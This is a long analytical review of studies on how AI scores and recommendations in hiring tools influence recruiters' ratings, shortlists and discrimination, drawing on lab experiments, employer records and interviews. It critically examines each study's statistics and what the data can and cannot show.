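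The researchers then recruited 507 people who worked in the US technology sector, 84% of whom had hiring experience. Each was paid $20 to assess two men and two women based on their interview answers and short profiles. The evaluators rated how well each applicant would perform in the job on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that their ratings would help decide which applicants advanced, and the researchers later made job offers to several applicants. The evaluators' fee did not depend on how accurate their ratings were.

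One group of 202 evaluators saw each applicant's first name but no score. A second group of 145 saw the name and the AI score. A third saw neither.

Among evaluators who saw names, the average rating was 73.1 without scores and 56.3 with them. The software's average was 31.3. Seeing the scores therefore moved ratings, on average, about 40% of the way towards the software's (16.8 of 41.8 points). This is a weight of advice for the group as a whole, and it did not require anyone to commit to a first estimate. Individual evaluators may have differed widely, with some ignoring the scores and others copying them.

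Lower ratings do not necessarily mean fewer interviews. If every rating fell by 17 points, a recruiter who interviewed the top five applicants would still choose the same five. But if the pass mark were 60, an applicant with an average rating would pass only if the recruiter had not seen the software's scores. The software's score of 31 was ordinary for this pool, though an evaluator might reasonably have read it as poor.

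The scores may also have changed how applicants compared with one another. The middle half of the ratings fell between 64 and 85 without the scores and between 37 and 77 with them. Evaluators were using much more of the scale, which could change who was rated highest as well as the general level of the ratings.

The paper mainly examines the gender gap in ratings. Evaluators who saw names but no scores rated men 2.9 points higher than women (*p* = 0.03). There was no such gap when names were hidden, which suggests that evaluators were responding to gender rather than to differences in the applicants' answers or experience. When evaluators saw both names and scores, the gap was 1.1 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.61). The software scored women slightly higher than men, at 32 against 30, but that difference could be due to chance.

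Avery and colleagues conclude that the scores closed the gap between men's and women's ratings, but their study provides much stronger evidence that scores changed ratings than that they reduced bias. The gap was statistically significant only when evaluators did not see the scores, but this does not prove that the gaps with and without scores differ. After adjusting for the applicants' characteristics and AI scores, the estimated gap was 3.0 points when evaluators did not see the scores and 0.4 points when they did. The difference of 2.6 points has a standard error of roughly 2.1, so it could easily have arisen by chance. If the scores did narrow the gap, one possible reason is that they gave evaluators information about the individual woman, leaving less room for assumptions about women in general.

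Any reduction would also depend on the software treating men and women alike, because evaluators who give weight to a biased score pass on part of its bias.

In a more recent field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found that recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. If that holds more widely, it would be a reason to give good software more weight, but employers can't learn from it how much weight recruiters actually give the software.

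### Fair and discriminatory advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when the software does discriminate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report on the study. An earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes the same experiment.

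The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The "applicants" were members of the public who had earlier completed a task. For the hiring version, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those in human resources earned an average of about €6, based on how many sums one of the people they had hired got right. The person hired received about €4.30.

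The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- no AI
- a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality
- a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans

The software graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. Participants knew which kind of AI they had, and those with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

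Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI no less than others followed the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, says this suggests that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

But participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, but people with AI earned no more than people without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

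The advice nevertheless changed which groups participants favoured. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

A small influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. If a biased tool changes 5% of choices between a man and a woman, each time in the man's favour, then over 1,000 such choices, 50 jobs will go to men instead of women.

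Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences partly predicted whom they chose, and did so about equally well with either AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it favored the same kinds of applicant they did, but those people might have made the same choices without it.

There was also a financial reason to follow the discriminatory tool. The generic hiring model predicted performance correctly 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, although the researchers did not test either model on a separate set of applicants. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Only 13 people took part in these interviews and the related workshops, but the answer is a problem for any safeguard that relies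 on recruiters to resist a biased tool their employer has chosen.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The preference for human advice in the French and conjoint studies is compatible with the large effect of scores on ratings in the technology study, because these studies measured different things. Asking recruiters which source they trust more, or making them trade one off against the other, shows which they prefer, but not how they would judge an applicant if the algorithm's advice were the only advice they had.

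The two studies also recorded judgments differently. The technology evaluators rated applicants on a scale of 0 to 100, which can register a small change of opinion. The Joint Research Centre's participants had to choose one of two applicants, so their choices would not have changed if low scores had made them think less of both equally. The weight of 0.40 on ratings and the 55% rate of following recommendations measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the American evaluators were more easily influenced.

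Participants also had different reasons to believe the advice. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how often their tool was right and let them test it. The French participants read that HR Predict used the latest developments in AI, but its recommendation was either right or wrong. In the Italian and German experiment, participants learned whether the tool took gender and nationality into account. Giving little weight to a tool may be sensible when its accuracy is unknown, but someone who knows the tool is right 85% of the time probably makes worse decisions by doing so.

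The studies show no clear relationship between the stakes of a decision and the influence of scores. Scores had a substantial effect on the technology evaluators, whose ratings affected real job applicants. The Joint Research Centre's participants, who had a few euros at stake, largely did not follow the advice. Too much else differed between those experiments to attribute the difference in influence to the stakes. To isolate the effect of stakes, a researcher would have to give recruiters the same applicants and advice, and randomly vary what the recruiters or applicants stood to gain.

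### What short tasks leave out

All these tasks were too brief to show how a recruiter's trust in a tool changes over a year of use. The French participants compared two CVs, the technology evaluators rated four applicants, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour. In the French study, people who already used such software at work trusted the algorithm slightly less than the other participants did. Using the software may have made them more sceptical, or they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

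Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned immediately whether each practice decision was correct, which rarely happens in real hiring. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. Neither experiment shows how recruiters respond to the slow and partial feedback they get at work.

The participants also worked outside their usual organizations, with no hiring manager to complain about a weak shortlist and no company policy requiring them to explain why they had overridden a score. Such pressures could make recruiters more or less willing to overrule the software.

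The experiments also could not measure filtering, because the researchers decided which applicants each participant assessed. Employers' records of overrides may capture more of recruiters' daily work, but they usually lack a comparison group.

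## Records and field studies of hiring tools in use

An employer's records cover months or years of ordinary work, including hiring for real vacancies. Hoffman, Kahn and Li used such records in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) to study how often managers hired against the advice of a job test and how long the people they hired stayed. The paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018.

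### Overruling a job test

The 15 firms in the study were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry, marking standardized tests or answering calls. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behaviour in various job situations. From the answers, an algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate potential) and 20% red (the lowest rating).

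The firms encouraged their human resources managers, whom the test's vendor calls recruiters, to consider the colours, but let them hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. They grouped the applicants whom one manager was considering at one location in one month, then calculated

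exception rate = [*Y*ₕ × *G*ᵤ + *R*ₕ × (*G*ᵤ + *Y*ᵤ)] / largest possible number of exceptions

where *G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts h and u mean hired and unhired.

Suppose a manager has four jobs to fill and 20 applicants, of whom ten are green, six yellow and four red. She hires three greens and one yellow. Seven greens go unhired, so the yellow hire counts as seven exceptions. If she had hired all four reds, she would have passed over 16 better-rated people each time, making 64 exceptions, the maximum possible. Her exception rate is 7/64, or 11%. If she had hired two greens, one yellow and one red, it would have been 21/64, or 33%.

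On average, managers made 22% of the maximum possible number of exceptions. This rate is different from the share of hires that went against the test. The average pool had about 260 applicants, of whom 19% were hired. With the usual mix of colours, hiring at random from a pool like that would produce a rate of about 32%. By this rough comparison, managers' choices were closer to the test's advice than random choices would have been, but fell well short of strict compliance.

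Even the gap between 22% and 32% does not measure influence, because a manager who never looked at the colours might still have preferred many of the green applicants after interviewing them. The records also overstate how often managers overruled the test, because they do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the formula would count exceptions even though she had followed the advice.

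### How the hires turned out

Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training, so turnover was expensive. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after they compared managers at the same location and accounted for applicants' colour ratings. They also had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions were hiring more productive people instead.

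To interpret this result, they model the manager's payoff from hiring an applicant as

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager to the applicant, and *k* is the weight she gives it, from 0 to 1. The attraction might be a shared hobby or an honest but mistaken impression from an interview. The manager also has some information about *a* that the test lacks. If *k* is 0, she overrules the test only when that information justifies it, so managers who make more exceptions should make better hires. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite, and they conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Some individual exceptions may still have been good decisions.

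The firms did not randomly give some managers more freedom than others. A manager whose green applicants happened to be unusually weak might have made more exceptions and also ended up with worse hires, even if her judgement was sound.

The better evidence that the test influenced hiring comes from its introduction at different locations at different times. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after adjustment for location, date and other factors. The colours could have produced this improvement only if managers paid attention to them. The gain also grew over time, perhaps because managers were still learning to use the test. An hour-long experiment could not detect such growth.

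Other factors may explain part of the gain. The long questionnaire may have put off applicants who were not serious about the job and would soon have left it. A firm might also have changed other hiring practices at the same time, although the vendor knew of none. Applicants had no colour ratings before testing began, so the records cannot show which decisions the test changed.

### Optional recommendations at Jobindex

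The Danish portal Jobindex logs recruiters' actions in much more detail. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that its recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the software first listed 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter could assess people on the list or skip it, then search the CV database herself. Recruiters typically contacted about 20 candidates per job.

Recruiters skipped the software's recommendations for 21,695 jobs, or 37%. This shows that they felt free to work without them, which is more than most employers' records show. It does not show how closely they followed the recommendations for the other 37,070 jobs.

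Kaya and Bogers focused mainly on gender. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the equivalent share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances of being contacted and 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's. The search results hid names, photographs and gender. For comparison, the researchers calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates the software ranked highest.

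| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – found on the list | 0.791 |
| – found in the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the list found about a quarter of the people they contacted there, assuming the ratio for these recruiters is roughly a weighted average of the two ratios below it. They found the rest themselves, so the software was far from determining whom they contacted.

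Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists, and suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches. The difference between 0.854 and 0.813 cannot establish that effect, because recruiters chose which recommendations to skip. They often decided by the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, both of which could affect how many suitable women were in the database.

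The published figures suggest that the two sets of jobs did differ. The software's full lists of 100, which no recruiter had edited, had a ratio of 0.659 in the jobs where recruiters checked them and 0.642 across all jobs. This implies about 0.61 in the skipped jobs, so the software also found relatively fewer women for those jobs. The gap of nearly 0.05 is at least as large as the 0.04 difference that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people and software.

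The paper also gives the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063, which is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813. It is therefore unclear how far to trust the reported statistical significance of the combined result.

Even the higher ratio for later searches could have arisen without any change in the recruiter's judgement. The list contained proportionately more men, so a recruiter who had already contacted the best people on it would have had fewer suitable men left to find.

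The ratio is also an imperfect measure of fairness because it compares the people contacted with everyone who had a CV online, rather than with those qualified for the job. In a month with many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, the ratio would fall even if recruiters treated male and female electricians alike. Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within 87 job categories. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of them, including some where most candidates were women, such as childcare.

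To find out whether the recommendations influence recruiters, Jobindex could hide them for a random selection of jobs. It could then check its logs to see whether recruiters who had seen the list searched differently and contacted different people than those who had not.

### After the pymetrics recommendation

The pymetrics dataset is larger but stops earlier in the hiring process. It covers nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. It includes the software's score and recommendation for each application, but not whether anyone at the employer opened the file, interviewed the applicant or made an offer.

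Bommasani and colleagues infer that employers rejected most of the 41.8% of applications that the software did not recommend, because there were too many applications to read. The inference is reasonable, but the volume of applications shows only that employers needed some way to narrow the field. Even the recommended applications were too many for most recruiters to read carefully, so employers would have needed another filter anyway. If an employer filtered first by referrals or a required degree, some applicants whom pymetrics had not recommended might have reached a recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies probably use different additional screening tools.

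This uncertainty matters for their main findings on race. When they examined each position separately, the software's recommendations showed adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Pooling the positions had hidden this problem. How much of the disparity in recommendations became a disparity in interviews depends on how closely recruiters followed the software.

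Suppose the software recommends 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants for a job. The ratio of these rates is 0.70, and ratios below 0.80 commonly draw scrutiny. The table shows what happens if a recruiter interviews 10% of the recommended applicants, depending on how the recruiter treats the applicants who were not recommended.

| Share of other applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Ratio |
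|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

In this example, the software gives the same advice each time. Assuming the recruiter adds no bias of her own, she passes on the whole disparity if she considers only the recommended applicants, and none of it if she ignores the recommendations.

### Applicants from the bottom half

Bommasani and colleagues report that, in smaller pools, applicants from the bottom half of a ranking reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The figure comes from *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a ranking designed to be fair leads to fair outcomes when people make the final selection.

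The figure alone does not show how much the ranking influenced those people, because that depends on how often applicants in the top half succeeded. Suppose ten people apply and those in the bottom half each have a 25% chance of making the shortlist. With five places on the shortlist, those in the top half must have a 75% chance, so rank matters a lot. With three places, they have only a 35% chance, so rank matters much less.

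Even a large difference between the halves could mean that the ranking had identified the stronger applicants, whom people would have chosen anyway. To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher would have to place the same applicant at different positions on the list. A figure from smaller pools also cannot substitute for what is missing from the pymetrics records.

### Comparing the algorithm with the recruiter

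Some field studies test whether an algorithm chooses better candidates than recruiters do. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a field experiment with machine-learning software that screened CVs. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* that Cowgill showed the software selected better candidates than human reviewers did and raised the interview rate for applicants from non-traditional backgrounds.

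A result like this can justify giving the algorithm more weight, but it does not show how much weight recruiters would give it if the employer showed them its score and let them decide. They might overrule it often enough to lose some of the benefit, as the managers in the job-test study did.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared algorithms with recruiters using past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the applicants selected for interview by a conventional machine-learning model, compared with 10% of those selected by its recruiters. The model would also have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. The recruiters made their choices without the model, so these figures estimate what would happen if the firm simply adopted the model's picks. If recruiters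 received the scores only as advice, the gain in hiring rate and the loss in diversity would depend on how far recruiters followed the scores.

*After the Algorithms* (2024), by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, studies "meta-algorithmic judgments" in hiring at a large company with many sites. The term appears to mean people's judgements about an algorithm's output. Bommasani and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that human judgements informed by algorithmic recommendations can be more discriminatory than human judgements alone.

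The Jobindex results seem to show the opposite, since recruiters who checked the software's list contacted a more balanced group than those who skipped it. Both findings could be right, because the effect of adding a person depends on which recommendations that person rejects, and recruiters at different organizations may reject different ones.

Suppose software recommends 20 of 50 male applicants and 20 of 50 female applicants. A manager interviews 18 of the recommended men but only 12 of the recommended women, and nobody else. Women's interview rate is two thirds of men's, although the software recommended both groups at the same rate. The manager might find her choices easier to defend because everyone she interviewed had a favourable recommendation. If the software had favoured men, a manager could correct that bias by rejecting more of the men it recommended.

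### A randomized trial of AI interview reports

Aka and colleagues conducted two randomized trials with real vacancies on micro1, an online recruitment platform that sells AI interviews. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. In a 30- to 40-minute interview, the candidate answers questions and follow-ups from the software and, for technical jobs, completes a short coding task. The recruiter then receives a report with an overall score out of 100, a rating for each skill, a score from the software that monitors for cheating, and a link to the video and transcript.

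The first trial involved 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who did not. All the recruiters also saw the CV and a score for how well it matched the job. They shortlisted 140 applicants for an interview with a hiring manager who did not know about the experiment, and 108 attended.

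The hiring manager passed 46% of the candidates from recruiters who had seen the report, compared with 29% of those from recruiters who had not. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points. Candidates who missed the final interview count as failures in these figures.

The report also changed which candidates recruiters chose. Candidates shortlisted with the report had CV scores about 5.5 points lower on average than those on the control group's shortlist, but were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least "mid-level" on every skill the AI had assessed. Because the researchers had assigned applicants at random, these differences are direct evidence of the report's influence.

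The trial by Aka and colleagues does not isolate the persuasive effect of the score, because the report gave recruiters new evidence as well as an evaluation of it. A recruiter who read the transcript and concluded that the applicant knew the programming language JavaScript might have made the same choice without the rating. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the report's content from recruiters' response to it. Recruiters rarely used the link to the video and transcript, so the ratings probably accounted for most of the report's effect, but the trial did not test this.

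A researcher could isolate the effect of the ratings by giving every recruiter the transcript and showing the ratings to only half of them. It would also help to record which files recruiters opened. The largest set in this trial had 266 applicants, few enough to read in full, but a recruiter could still have sorted them by AI score and stopped partway. Her shortlist would then reflect which files she opened as well as any influence of the scores on her judgment.

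Each recruiter also stayed in the same group throughout. If only a few took part, some of the gap between the groups could reflect differences between the recruiters themselves. The control group still saw an algorithmic CV match score, so the trial measures the value of adding an AI interview report to that score. A comparison with recruiters who saw only CVs might have given a different result.

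### Filtering without a rejection rule

The second trial provides clearer evidence of filtering. Aka and colleagues randomized 34,493 applicants for a junior software engineering job either to a conventional process or to one that started with an AI interview. A quarter of the 25,536 people invited to the interview completed it, and the software labeled 287 of them "pass".

The recruiters could still shortlist anyone, including the 19,133 people who had not completed the interview. Aka and colleagues report that in practice the recruiters did not consider those applicants and concentrated on people who had passed the interview. About three quarters of the applicants in this group therefore dropped out of consideration without anyone rejecting them individually.

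The recruiters were formally free to choose from 25,536 people, but this meant little when they worked mainly from a group of a few hundred. Their workload gave them a strong reason to do so, since reading the invited applicants' files at three minutes each would have taken one person nearly 1,300 hours. An employer could still accurately say that a person had chosen all 35 people on the shortlist and that the software had rejected nobody.

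Candidates from the AI process passed the final interview 54% of the time, compared with 34% from the conventional one. The difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' permutation test (*p* = 0.15), which measures how often randomly relabelling the finalists would produce a gap this large. The result combines at least three effects: recruiters had more information, less motivated applicants may have dropped out, and the AI process started with nearly three times as many applicants. Someone who wants to know whether recruiters exercise independent judgement needs to separate these effects, though an employer that cares only about the quality of its shortlist may not need to.

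### What the records leave out

Each of these datasets lacks something that a researcher would need to measure a score's influence on individual decisions.

| Study | Human decisions recorded | Later outcome | Comparison without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hires, but not offers | Time in the job | Earlier hires, who had no colour rating |
| Kaya and Bogers | CVs viewed, clicked and contacted | Candidate's reply | Jobs where recruiters chose to skip the list |
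| Bommasani and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Aka and colleagues, first trial | Shortlist | Final interview result | Random assignment, but with a CV score |

None of these records includes what the recruiter thought of an applicant before seeing the software's output. A tracking system could ask for a quick rating first, but employers buy these tools largely to save time, and this would use up some of the time saved. Hiding the score for a random share of vacancies avoids the extra step, so it is more practical for a busy employer.

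### Why outsiders rarely get the data

Researchers generally need a company's permission to study its hiring tool. Hoffman and colleagues got their data from a vendor they agreed not to name, and they could not say exactly what job the workers did. Only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to its dataset. Micro1 did not let Aka and colleagues see how its software turned an interview into ratings.

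Under the contract for the pymetrics data, the company had 30 days to review a draft and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. The researchers could not share the data without the company's consent, and they had to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the agreement. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, so other researchers cannot simply ask them for the file and check the results.

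The need for permission may also bias the evidence. A vendor that suspects its recommendations are poor, or that recruiters ignore them, has little reason to give researchers access. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings of adverse impact will discourage other companies from sharing data or asking applicants about their race.

Researchers can study hiring without vendors' cooperation by sending fictitious applications to real employers. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 to 108 large US companies. This method can reveal discrimination in callbacks, but not whether software or a recruiter was responsible. Data from laboratory studies are easier to share, and Fabris and colleagues have published theirs openly as *Shortlisted CVs*, but such data cannot replace records of how employers use a commercial tool.

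Audits do not provide the missing evidence, because they usually test the software's output. Bommasani and colleagues point out that auditing a model in isolation cannot show what happens once employers use it. In the example of the manager who rejected more of the recommended women, the software would pass an audit of its recommendations.

Employers have no general duty to report how often recruiters reject a software recommendation. Neither New York City's Local Law 144 nor the EU AI Act requires them to publish that rate. In the United States, companies with at least 100 employees report the demographics of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year, but those reports don't cover individual applications or scores. Published rejection rates would help identify recruiters who almost never disagree with the software, but without a comparison group the rates could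 not show why.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access to hiring algorithms, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Such a law would have to cover employers as well as vendors. The pymetrics dataset came from a willing vendor but contained no interview decisions, because employers made those after receiving the recommendations.

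## What recruiters say about their own use of scores

Researchers who cannot get an employer's records can still ask recruiters how they work. Surati and colleagues asked participants to recount a recent hire, explain where they had used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text), and say whether they still felt in control. Nearly all said they did, but their accounts of the work itself were less reassuring.

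### Claims of control

One recruiter said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for any "real decisions" in hiring.

Another senior recruiter used an AI agent to screen CVs. She said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% of applicants it approved on to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. The recruiter who compared her office's screening tool to a filter also saw no need to double-check which applicants it removed.

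The senior recruiter has some control because she sets the bot's instructions and answers for the outcome, but she can do both without judging a single applicant. If 1,000 people apply and she advances all 150 whom the bot approves, she adds no judgment of her own at that stage. She may later notice that some of the 150 interview badly, but she will not find good applicants among the other 850 unless she opens some of their files.

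Most recruiters may be less trusting than that. In the Greenhouse survey, only about a fifth of respondents were very confident in their systems. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* gives the sample as 665 US recruiters and hiring managers. The survey's sponsor sells hiring software, and the question was about confidence rather than behaviour, so a recruiter who doubts her system can still leave the applicants it rejects unchecked.

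Some recruiters influence how the software scores applicants. At Huntress, a cybersecurity company that gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role, recruiters decide how much weight each job requirement carries in an applicant's score. The consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing a sourcing bot with its own manual selection, found that the bot missed candidates the firm's reviewers preferred, and worked with the vendor to adjust the algorithm. In both cases, recruiters and software will agree more often because the recruiters' preferences shaped the software, whether or not those preferences were good.

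### Criteria, rubrics and summaries

Software can also affect a decision before anyone reads a score. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it often writes the criteria recruiters use and summarizes the information they evaluate.

The director who said his team made no real decisions with AI also described how the team prepares for a vacancy. Google's Gemini transcribes a conversation with the hiring manager about the job and picks out themes. The team then uses AI to write the interview questions and the rubric, the list of criteria interviewers mark candidates against. He said they did not have to do much beyond that. His team once used an AI-generated rubric that nobody had reviewed. Item seven should not have been there, and the interviewers had not asked the candidates about it.

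One irrelevant item in a rubric can change who gets the job. Suppose a rubric has ten items, each marked out of 5, and the seventh is irrelevant.

| Candidate | Nine relevant items | Item seven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Ben | 34 | 5 | 39 |

Ben wins, although Anna did better on everything that matters. The software never scored either of them, and the interviewers could truthfully say they had awarded every mark themselves. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to give some interviewers an AI-written rubric and others one written by a person, then compare how they ranked the same candidates. An experiment that only showed or hid algorithmic scores would miss it.

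Summaries work differently, because they can favour one candidate over another. One recruiter has an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's interview answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but he said people very rarely review it. Another recruiter tells her tool what to summarise, such as a candidate's experience with large corporate clients, and pastes the result into the candidate's scorecard. Even a hiring manager who judges independently cannot give a candidate credit for a strong answer that the summary leaves out.

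A third participant, however, acknowledged that using AI affects decisions, because "you are going to lean on it" for information. He uses it to find patterns among the people his team has spoken to, then to build an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan.

These accounts are good evidence that AI wrote much of the material and that some recruiters barely edited it, but weaker evidence for the "profound" influence that Surati and colleagues infer. A rubric drawn from a conversation with the hiring manager may closely resemble the one the recruiter would have written, in which case the same person would probably get the job. The study also provides little evidence about numerical scores. Several of the products discussed can score video interviews, but no participant mentioned using that function.

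### Where recruiters stop reading

An earlier study was more relevant to scores. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and human resources staff between June and September 2020. Eight mainly discussed tools that search for candidates, and seven discussed tools that assess applicants through games, written tasks or recorded video.

One of the seven was an analyst whose company used pymetrics games to select interns. He said that people in the top tiers advanced and that his colleagues rarely reviewed those in the bottom tier. His account supports the assumption that Bommasani and colleagues had to make about the pymetrics data, but it comes from one person at one employer.

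A talent acquisition manager set his own cutoff after looking at how many people had completed the assessment and how their scores were distributed, so an applicant could miss it because many others had applied that month. He wanted to keep the time savings while adding "a human sense" to the result. A consultant with a background in workplace psychology objected to hard cutoffs and thought that game scores should only supplement other information. Some teams used cutoffs anyway because they had too many applicants. In the study, recruiters were less involved in evaluating applicants at employers that hired on a larger scale.

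The same manager also marked assessments himself. His mark replaced the software's score, and the software learned from it. How much control this gave him depends on whether he saw the software's score before marking. If he did, and it pulled his mark towards it, the software would be learning from a mark it had already influenced. The two would then agree more and more without either becoming more accurate.

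### Seven months inside one company

People describe their work as more orderly than it is, and researchers can correct for this by observing them. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) report in *Hiring Algorithms* on 726 hours of observation at a multinational they call MultiCo, between October 2018 and April 2019. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee posts. Applicants played games, and an algorithm gave each applicant a percentage match with the traits of the company's top performers.

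The human resources team involved a person at every step. In the first step, staff manually rejected applicants using a fixed threshold. An HR manager told a new colleague that the team did this to assess everyone the same way.

In weekly meetings, the researchers saw the team make exceptions. Staff required a match of at least 85% for a management programme in Germany, where the company had plenty of applicants, but said they could not be so picky for a supply programme in the UK. They also let through people who fell just short, sometimes with no more discussion than "Can we give him a chance?" Most overrides were of this kind, and someone 30 points below the threshold had little chance of one.

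A sales manager tried to hire his own intern, who had been rejected for scoring 30% on a game. The manager had watched the intern do the job well and was furious that the game counted for more. The HR team defended the rejection as a matter of consistency, even though it was bending the threshold for others. The manager had the kind of information that human review is supposed to add, but he had no authority over the step at which the software's score mattered.

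The score counted for less at the final panels, where senior managers chose whom to hire. HR staff showed them a word cloud of each candidate's dominant traits and helped them turn the traits into questions. If the software rated a candidate high on "emotionality", for example, the managers might ask whether emotions had ever got in the way. The software could therefore influence an interview without recommending anyone. But some managers worried that the algorithm would fill the company with similar people, and they deliberately looked for qualities it did not measure.

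When the company compared scores with outcomes, it found that assessors had rejected candidates with 92% matches. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, and the manager in charge of the algorithm asked the same about the human assessment. The rejections could not settle the question, because most low scorers were already out of the process and the assessors were choosing among people with similar scores. Even a useful score might then have predicted little about who would impress them.

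Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed the development of a hiring system at a large international organization for two years. The developers wanted to get experts "out the loop", so that the system would learn from data alone. They ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, while the experts began to reflect on how they made their own judgements. By the end, the organization combined what the system learned from data with the experts' knowledge. After people and software have influenced each other for that long, it is hard to say what the recruiters would have decided without the software, because their own standards may have changed.

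### Reasons for going against the software

Interviews are particularly useful for learning why recruiters disagree with a tool. A technical recruiter told Li and colleagues that she often succeeded with people who met 75% to 80% of the requirements. She feared that an algorithm would hide them, so she searched manually and reordered the results. She also said that some sites were removing the manual options, which made the software harder to avoid.

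Another participant skipped his company's required assessment because he thought a strong candidate would refuse it. He called that candidate the best hire he had made. This overrode the procedure rather than a score, since the candidate had none. People also remember this kind of override, and a recruiter who bends the rules for ten candidates may describe only the one who did very well.

By 2025, applicants were using AI to rewrite their CVs to match the job description, which gave recruiters a newer reason for doubt. Several participants in the study by Surati and colleagues had come to distrust CVs that fitted too well, and one said she now dug into the experience of candidates who seemed perfect. If recruiters extend this suspicion to match scores, an applicant who scores 98% could do worse than one who scores 85%. A study that measured only the average effect of higher scores could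 miss this.

Some of these recruiters fell back on gut instinct and their sense of who would fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left "so much room for bias". Her judgement might be independent of the software but still worse than a mediocre score.

### Pressure and lost skills

Many recruiters did not feel free to refuse the tools. One said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the coming year, and that a leader had told everyone to look for ways to use it more. Another said that the company was asking them to use it. Others mentioned colleagues who filled vacancies faster, or said they received too many irrelevant applications to get through unaided.

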